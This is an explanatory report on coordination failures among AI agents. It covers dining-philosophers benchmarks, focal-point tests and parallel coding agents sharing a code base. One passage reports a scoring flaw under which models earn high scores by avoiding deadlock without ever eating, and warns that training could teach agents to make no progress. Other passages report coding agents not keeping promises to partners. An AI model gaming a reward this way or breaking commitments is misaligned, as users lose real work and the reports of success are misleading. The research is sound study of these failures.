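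Designers could give standing still a larger penalty, but this would also make uncoordinated cars more likely to collide. In the crossing game, each agent lost 1 when both waited. If each lost 20 instead, each would go with probability 21/121, by the same algebra. Both would then wait in 68% of encounters instead of 96%, but they would collide in 3% instead of 0.04%. A car programmed to wait less therefore also needs a rule about who goes first. The four-way stop provides one at a dark junction, which makes Drutchas's proposal safer than only programming cars to wait less.

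Friedman reported that after the power cut, Philip Koopman, who had earlier studied the limits of RSS, warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. An earthquake might also cut off the wireless links that carry remote advice and fleet-wide instructions. Each car would then have to detect a citywide power failure on its own, perhaps from several dark traffic lights in a row.

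## Can language-model agents coordinate over shared resources?

Two programs can conflict by trying to use the same file at the same time. Suppose two agents each copy a settings file, change a different line and save the result. The last save erases the other agent's change because it is based on an outdated copy. Locking the file prevents this by letting only one agent change it at a time, but the others have to wait. If one agent locks the settings file and needs the database, while another locks the database and needs the settings file, neither can continue.

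Many software agents now run on language models, which read a description of a task and choose the next action, such as editing a file or running a test. People often run several copies of one model at once on the same code base, the files that make up a program. The copies tend to reason alike, which helps when they have to make the same choice but causes trouble when they have to make different ones.

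### The dining philosophers

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the problem as a dinner. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left and hold it, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. This situation meets all four of Coffman's conditions for a deadlock.

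There are two classical remedies:

- **A fixed order.** Number the forks from 1 to 5, and have everyone take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A philosopher holding one fork is then always waiting for a higher-numbered one. In a circle of waiting philosophers, the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round and still end up where they started, which is impossible.
- **Breaking symmetry.** Have one philosopher take the right fork first while the others take the left.

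At this table, both remedies produce the same behaviour. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 takes fork 1 first, on the opposite side from everyone else's first fork. A fixed order also works for other arrangements, such as programs that each need three of a hundred files. Neither remedy needs messages, but they don't guarantee that everyone eats, because a quick neighbour could keep getting to a fork first.

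### Five copies of one model at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five copies of one model play the philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step, a philosopher sees the state of its own two forks and chooses to take the left one, take the right one, put down what it holds, or wait. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A philosopher that holds both forks eats and then automatically puts them back. The standard prompt warns about deadlock and asks for as many meals as possible, but does not suggest a strategy.

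The table shows how often the philosophers deadlocked without exchanging messages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Player | All act at once | Take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74%) | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86%) | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% (59–88%) | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97%) | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% (5–30%) | 0% |

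No model had a lower deadlock rate than random play, although GPT-5.2's range overlaps with it. Consistency seems to be harmful here because the philosophers need at least one of them to choose a different side. If each philosopher tosses a coin between left and right on the first step, all five choose the same side one time in 16. If each reaches left 95% of the time, all five do so 77% of the time. Walkers in a corridor, by contrast, benefit from a strong shared preference for one side.

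Taking turns removed deadlock for most models, because each agent could see what the others had just done. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still sometimes deadlocked. In its deadlocked episodes, Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, and the episodes ran out of time. DPBench counts such timeouts as deadlocks, so its figures include standoffs with no circle of philosophers each waiting for the next.

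### What removed the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often. All the philosophers still acted at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
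| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt giving odd and even philosophers different first forks | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers and ten forks | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages fails in the same way as when two drones both announce a climb. If all five philosophers announce that they will take the left fork, they learn that their plans clash but must act before hearing anyone's new plan. Further rounds let them settle into different roles. With three rounds, the philosophers did what they had announced about 76% of the time. If each did so independently of the others, all five would have followed their announcements only about a quarter of the time, so the agreement evidently did not need everyone to keep to it. Giving Gemini a memory of the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

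The researchers call the odd-and-even prompt "resource ordering" and the waiting prompt "symmetry breaking". Neither prompt exactly matches a classical remedy. The odd-and-even rule prevents a circle by making some philosophers start with the left fork and others with the right, without numbering the forks. The waiting prompt makes a circle less likely but does not rule it out.

The effect of group size is harder to explain. If Gemini's deadlocks came from each philosopher independently reaching for the same side on the first step, doubling the group would reduce the rate only from 90% to 81%. Something else must have changed, perhaps how the model responded to a prompt about ten philosophers. Llama 4 Maverick showed a similar drop, from 77% to 17%.

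The experiments were small, with 20 to 30 episodes per condition. Observing no deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The researchers tested repeated rounds of messages, memory and alternative prompts on only one model, Gemini. The most successful prompts supplied much of the answer, so the results show that Gemini can follow a rule but leave open whether it can find one. These prompts are still useful to designers because adding a paragraph to a prompt adds very little computation, whereas several rounds of messages required four to five times as many calls to the model.

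Deadlock rates under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90% across models, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether coordination succeeds.

### A high score without a single meal

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested later models in a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. They ran 630 episodes with groups of five, ten and fifteen philosophers. Each philosopher got five turns, in an order that changed every round, and eating was now a separate action. The table shows the results for groups of five, with 30 episodes per model. The meals are calculated from the reported throughput.

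| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.128 |

These rates are not directly comparable with DPBench's, but they show that taking turns does not by itself prevent deadlock. If the philosophers each take their left fork in turn, they still deadlock. The last to act can see that its right fork is gone, but it prevents the deadlock only if it notices this and leaves its left fork on the table for a neighbour.

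Mistral-Small scored almost as well as Claude although none of its philosophers ever ate. The reason is the formula:

score = (1 if there was no deadlock) + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × variance in meals − 0.1 × share of idle actions.

Throughput is the number of meals per turn. Mistral-Small avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes. This added an average of 0.833 to its score, and idle actions subtracted 0.006.

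Under this formula, eating can even lower the score. A meal takes at least three turns, so in five turns a philosopher can eat at most once. If a fraction *q* of the group eats, the meals add 0.1*q* to the score and the variance penalty removes 0.3*q*(1 − *q*). The score therefore rises only if *q* is more than two-thirds, which means at least four of the five philosophers must eat. All four commercial models lost slightly more through unequal meals than they gained from eating.

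In an extreme case from a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B never produced an instruction in a format the environment could read, so its philosophers did nothing and it scored 1.0 every time.

A reward like this could teach a model to avoid deadlock by making no progress. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained a version of Qwen3-14B on the same score, and its meals fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per episode while deadlocks rose slightly. But this was one short training run, and the change in score could easily be due to chance, so the result cannot show that the reward caused these changes.

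Conflict and progress therefore need separate measures. The deadlock rate is low both when philosophers share forks well and when they never touch them. The total number of meals is not enough either, because one philosopher might eat them all. Giving the no-deadlock bonus only when somebody has eaten might improve training, but the researchers did not test that.

### Making matching choices without messages

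In other tasks, agents succeed by choosing the same thing. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested whether more than 20 models could find focal points, the options that stand out to everyone. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had given to groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players chose from options such as days of the week or prizes, either simply picking one or trying to match an unseen partner's choice.

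The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choices score about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5. The table gives averages for three of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick one | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match your partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
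| Nottingham, pick one | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match your partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models gave similar answers even when nobody asked them to coordinate, and telling them to match a partner made only a modest difference. People's answers became much more alike when they tried to match. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, the models agreed less, and people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

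The models sometimes missed the answers that people choose when trying to match. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list of times, while the models split between two answers. People chose Florida from a list of places, but the models tended to choose whichever place came first, which fails when two agents see the list in different orders. People chose "win money" from a list of prizes, but the models most often chose "win chocolate". Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

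More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option anyway. Asking models to think like someone from the relevant city raised their scores, to 4.74 out of 5 on the Saturday-night question. Asking for the option most unlike the others also increased agreement on some questions, but the models agreed on "win nothing" and on Ontario, the only Canadian place in a list of American states. A person trying to match them would usually have chosen something else.

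Agreement among models can therefore make them worse at coordinating with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers to the matching questions with people's answers, the score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than with people's answers alone. The city prompt reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49.

The models did better in a bargaining game with a visible cue. Two players see disks on a board and separately decide which of them should get each one. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them, while a person paired with GPT-oss-120B earned about 61. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearer player earned at least 65 with a person. As with the philosophers, an explicit rule worked at least as well as a capable model that had to work out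 its own.

In a third test, models guessed where 65 missing hikers had ended up. Prompting them to look for prominent features such as trail junctions reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker was at such a feature, the prompt reduced the error by about 170 metres. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing the hiker's actual location, so a real search team would not know when to use the prompt.

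### Two coding agents and one program

Coding agents usually avoid locks by working on separate copies of the code, which a program such as Git then merges. The program reports a conflict if two agents changed the same lines, but it does not check whether changes to different lines will work together.

Conflicts between AI agents working on the same code are already common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of changes that AI agents had proposed to real projects. When copies of the same agent had worked in parallel, 19.8% of merges produced a conflict. About 42% of the conflict signals involved whole files, for example when one agent had edited a file that another had deleted.

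*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent had to add one feature, and the two features were compatible but usually affected the same code. The agents could message each other at any time. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25% of pairs produced a merged program that passed the tests for both features, roughly half the success rate of a single agent adding both. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

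Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 52% when it did not. But agents also have to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code should use.

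Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures in detail. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as though the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the rest, communication broke down. Since each agent worked on its own copy, neither could check the other's promises. Successful pairs made specific promises, such as naming the exact lines each would edit.

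Newer models have not removed the problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose users had made separate requests without knowing about each other. Some pairs of requests required changes to the same code. For example, one user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it sorted in reverse. One line of code can do both, but the two agents may each replace the old line with a different new one. In other pairs, the agents' code had to work together, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that uses it.

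The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both users. Cost is measured on requests that competed for the same code, relative to one agent doing both jobs.

| Arrangement | Same code | Code that must fit together | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both jobs | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two in parallel, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
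| Two in parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two in parallel, with messages and each other's full request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One finishes, then the other starts | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Knowing the other agent's request helped far more than being able to send messages, but it was also the most expensive arrangement. Letting one agent finish before the other started recovered most of the success lost by working in parallel, at almost no extra cost. Six combinations of other models and software showed the same broad pattern. But if a hundred agents worked one after another, the last would wait a very long time.

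Some pairs agreed on a good joint design but still caused a merge conflict by using different variable names or quotation marks. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to its partner, like two agents that both yield at a crossing. Even when two copies merge cleanly, a hidden mismatch may remain. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find such failures, which arise because one agent built on code that another had meanwhile changed.

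Agents sometimes coordinated worse with more information. The second agent overwrote its predecessor's edits in 30% of hand-offs when it could see the edit history, and in 15% when it could not. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often treated edits attributed to someone else as failed attempts at their own task.

### Deciding who edits what

If agents cannot reliably resolve conflicts while they work, a planner can assign the work beforehand. The planner in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) gives agents separate files where possible and decides the order of merging. In its main test, which resembles a common mistake, one agent changes invoices to record amounts in cents instead of dollars while another writes code to add them up. The two edits merge without a conflict, but the total is wrong unless the second agent knows about the change.

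With the planner, Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working program in all 15 attempts. It failed in all 15 without coordination, and in all 15 when it received only a warning that a teammate might be editing the file. GPT-5-Codex succeeded in five of five attempts with the planner, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. The planner told the agent exactly what would change, while the warning was deliberately vague, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from early information and how much from specific information. Muku was also testing his own tool, on tasks where people had already listed the files each job needed.

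Those lists will often be incomplete, because an agent may discover halfway through that it needs another file. *Claim Plane* (2026) checks permission before an agent writes and checks again if the code it depends on changes. The paper compares this with other approaches, including having a central agent delegate the work and having agents repair clashes afterwards in a fixed order. Asking permission during the work is more flexible than planning everything in advance, but agents must again wait, which brings back the risk of deadlock.

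Agents also have to give resources back. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks with conflicting reports, shared files and locks. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7% of the tasks, although it passed about two-thirds of the individual checks. Even the best models failed more than 58% of the checks on closing actions, often because they did not release a lock or hand over a job. The tasks were deliberately misleading and the other agents' messages were prerecorded, so these rates do not describe ordinary office work or live negotiation.

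A lock that an agent forgets to release can stop every other agent that needs the file, even without a circle of agents waiting for one another. The dining philosophers problem cannot show this failure when the forks return to the table automatically. Locks that expire after a set time, like the commitments between Sabet's drones, limit the damage. But a slow agent may still be writing when its lock expires and another agent takes over, so the system also has to reject late changes from the previous holder.
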